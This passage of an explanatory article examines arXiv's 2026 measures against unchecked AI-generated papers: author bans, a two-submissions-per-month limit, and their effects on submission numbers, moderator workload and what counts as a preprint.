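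Dietterich's examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary or a note to fill in a table with real numbers. Dietterich wrote that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", according to 404 Media. An author who leaves a note like that in a table may never have run the experiment.

The high standard of proof makes sense because automated reference checks raise many false alarms. A chatbot instruction left in a paper is much harder to explain away than a reference nobody can find.

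Dietterich said that after the year's ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting them to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension, and arXiv requires peer review first only in some cases, typically until they have had three papers accepted. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, three acceptances take 12 attempts on average, so meeting this condition could still take years.

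arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but a careless or dishonest submitter may have added people without asking them. Sigurðsson said that arXiv had seen several cases in which a complete outsider had listed a scientific collaboration as an author. It treats unauthorised authorship as misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration and does not suspend everyone.

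Research integrity specialists liked the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers or authorship. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University pointed out that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little to fear.

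The numbers support Richardson's concern about workload. Zhao and colleagues' estimate suggests that at least 2% of arXiv papers contain a fabricated reference, which would be about 800 of the papers submitted in September 2026. If each case took an hour, including appeals, arXiv would need about 800 hours a month to handle them, more than the roughly 670 hours it would take to look at every submission for one minute.

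Selective enforcement could still deter the people who submit most. Suppose arXiv catches one in 20 papers with unchecked AI output. An author who submits four such papers a year has a 19% chance of a ban (1 − 0.95⁴), and one who submits 24 has a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴). Banning authors is therefore a better deterrent than rejecting their papers, because a prolific author loses very little from one rejection.

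The best test would be whether fabricated references have become less common since May, but Zhao and colleagues' estimates for arXiv stop in August 2025. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv was rejecting a larger share of submissions and that the number it holds for closer inspection had risen even faster. That could mean that arXiv is catching more bad papers, receiving more of them, or both.

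### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. The limit covers all categories together and includes rejected papers. A paper counts only towards the limit of the person who submits it, so co-authors keep their own allowance. arXiv also limits each person to three active submissions at any time, but theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that this rule has existed since 2024.

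Boboris said that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. AI tools have made it unclear where that limit should be. Boboris called the new rule a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use these tools and improves its moderation software.

The argument for the limit is about fairness as well as volume. In a statement quoted by Gault, Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other authors then wait days or weeks for their papers to appear. A year earlier, Ginsparg had given a different diagnosis, when new submitters seemed to be the main problem. Both diagnoses can be true, since a newcomer with an AI agent can submit many papers, but endorsement addresses the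 problem of new submitters, while a monthly limit addresses that of authors who submit too many papers.

### Did the limit reduce submissions?

Submissions did not fall in the first month. Times Higher Education reported a record total for October, which was 4.4% higher than September's. October is often busy, so the fairest comparison is with the same two months of 2025. Ginsparg gave Singh a rounded figure of 26,000 submissions for September 2025.

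| Year | September | October | Change | Change per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 26,000 | 27,692 | 6.5% | about 2% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 42,152 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The last column adjusts for weekdays, because October 2025 had one more than September, while the two months of 2026 had 22 each. On that basis, submissions grew slightly faster after the limit than between the same months a year earlier. arXiv announced the limit on the day it took effect, so authors can't have inflated September's total by rushing to submit before the limit.

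One month of data can't rule out a small effect, since submissions might have reached 43,000 or 44,000 without the limit. But a large effect would have been visible, and there are good reasons not to expect one.

If nₖ is the number of people who would submit k papers in a month, a limit of two blocks this many papers:

blocked = Σ nₖ·(k − 2), for every k above 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people each want to submit one paper, 4,000 want to submit two and 600 want to submit four. That makes 40,400 papers, close to September's total. The limit would block two papers from each of the 600, or 1,200 papers (3%). arXiv's submissions grew by an average of 3.7% a month over the year to September, so one month of average growth would more than replace the blocked papers.

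Contaldi's author data suggest that the real distribution is similarly spread out. The limit could not have blocked most of September's mathematics papers, because none of their authors had more than two that month. It would not have blocked many of the rest either, because people are often listed as authors on papers that someone else submitted.

Groups can avoid the limit by taking turns submitting. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to have different members submit their papers, and arXiv's own guidance tells co-authors to coordinate. Someone working alone can only wait until the next month, so the limit mainly restricts solo authors, whose papers have increased fastest during the surge. But even a strict limit on solo authors will do little if AI agents allow many people to write one or two extra papers each.

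The limit could still save more time than the submission count suggests. In the example above, suppose that papers from the 600 heaviest submitters take five times as long to assess as anybody else's. Those papers then take up 24% of moderators' time, and halving the number of them reduces the total workload by 12%, even though submissions fall by only 3%. If Dietterich is right about who uses up moderators' time, any benefit should appear in their workload, and confirming it would require figures on the hours they spend.

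### Are moderators falling behind?

According to Boboris, the 40,363 submissions in September led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. At ten minutes each, the tickets would take 1,500 hours, more than twice as long as looking at every submission for a minute. A paper that raises questions therefore takes up much more of arXiv's time than one that goes straight through.

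Language models have also made it harder to tell which papers deserve attention. Ginsparg told Singh that an experienced moderator could once spot most unsuitable papers at a glance, because their authors clearly did not know the field. A machine-written paper can have a reasonable abstract and fluent paragraphs, and only someone who follows the argument will notice the missing steps. Ginsparg thinks good prose, once a sign of careful work, may now be a sign of careless work.

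Public submission and announcement dates up to July 2026 show no sustained increase in the usual wait for a paper to appear. In most categories, at least half of papers appeared within a working day or two, but some took much longer. In Computers and Society, half of the papers since 2015 appeared within two working days, while a tenth took about 21 working days or more.

Dietterich's remark about delays of days or weeks is compatible with this if he meant the minority of papers that arXiv puts on hold. The dates also cover only papers that arXiv eventually announced, and they stop before the record months of September and October, so delays may have grown since then. If the limit works as intended, the longest waits should shorten even if total submissions keep rising.

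### Is arXiv becoming a gatekeeper?

Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv is sacrificing the purpose of a preprint server to protect an outdated way of running one. Under the limit, the number of papers that become public depends on how many volunteers can read them, not on how much research people do. Avasthi says this will hurt, among others, a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline. A paper mill can get around the limit by rotating its submitters.

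Some of these drawbacks are small. The laboratory can have a second author submit the third paper. A student who wants to post four chapters alone needs two calendar months, but could post two at the end of one month and two a few days later, at the start of the next. But a month's delay can matter when two groups are racing for the same result. A moderator's mistaken rejection also uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Paper mills may find it harder to rotate submitters than Avasthi suggests, because each new submitter now needs an endorsement and risks a ban.

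Avasthi also thinks the surge is less unusual than arXiv claims, since submissions had already doubled between September 2016 and September 2024. But that doubling took eight years, and the next took two. Annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%, which is much harder for a volunteer system to adapt to.

More fundamentally, arXiv and Avasthi disagree about what belongs on a preprint server. arXiv lists thin, narrow papers among its problems and asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". Avasthi wants researchers to share single figures, failed experiments and unfinished analyses, because another group might be able to use them. This fits the original case for preprints, which let authors decide when their work was ready. But every item posted takes some attention from moderators and readers, and AI tools can produce small papers in almost unlimited numbers.

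Avasthi proposes letting software do more of the moderation instead. Authors would attach their raw data, code and records of how they used AI. Papers with thorough documentation would go through quickly, while others would wait for a closer look. Software could also recalculate statistics and check whether the methods support the claims. This would suit an experimental machine learning paper, but a mathematician may have little to attach besides the proof, and a company may refuse to release its data.

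Ginsparg has been building less ambitious tools that look for signs such as unusual text density or the bullet-point structure of chatbot answers. They are meant to help moderators choose what to read, not to replace their decisions. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of ideas for tools. The work is in testing and deploying them before AI models and authors' habits change again. Pangram's failure to recognise most text from one recent Meta model shows how quickly that can happen.

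Other preprint servers face the same pressure. SocArXiv, which covers the social sciences, paused papers on AI. Moderators can apply a pause by topic without judging quality, but it shuts out careful researchers along with careless ones. arXiv could hardly do the same, because the cs.AI label alone appeared on about 15% of its papers in September 2026.

Richardson told Times Higher Education that arXiv's position is especially awkward in AI, where having a complete paper on the site can bring status. Authors therefore have a reason to post weak work, and readers may take arXiv's acceptance as a sign of quality, which it was never meant to be. Stricter moderation could reduce the amount of weak work posted but make readers more likely to treat acceptance as a sign of quality.

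The rule also moves some of the vetting to journals and conferences. If all 12,133 reviews and position papers from 2025 had needed acceptance first, with four reports each, reviewers would have had to write about 48,500 reports, nearly two-thirds as many as ICLR collected in 2026. Many of these papers would have gone to a journal or conference anyway, so the true increase is smaller. But the rule gives authors who would have been content with a preprint a reason to seek peer review when conferences are already short of qualified reviewers.
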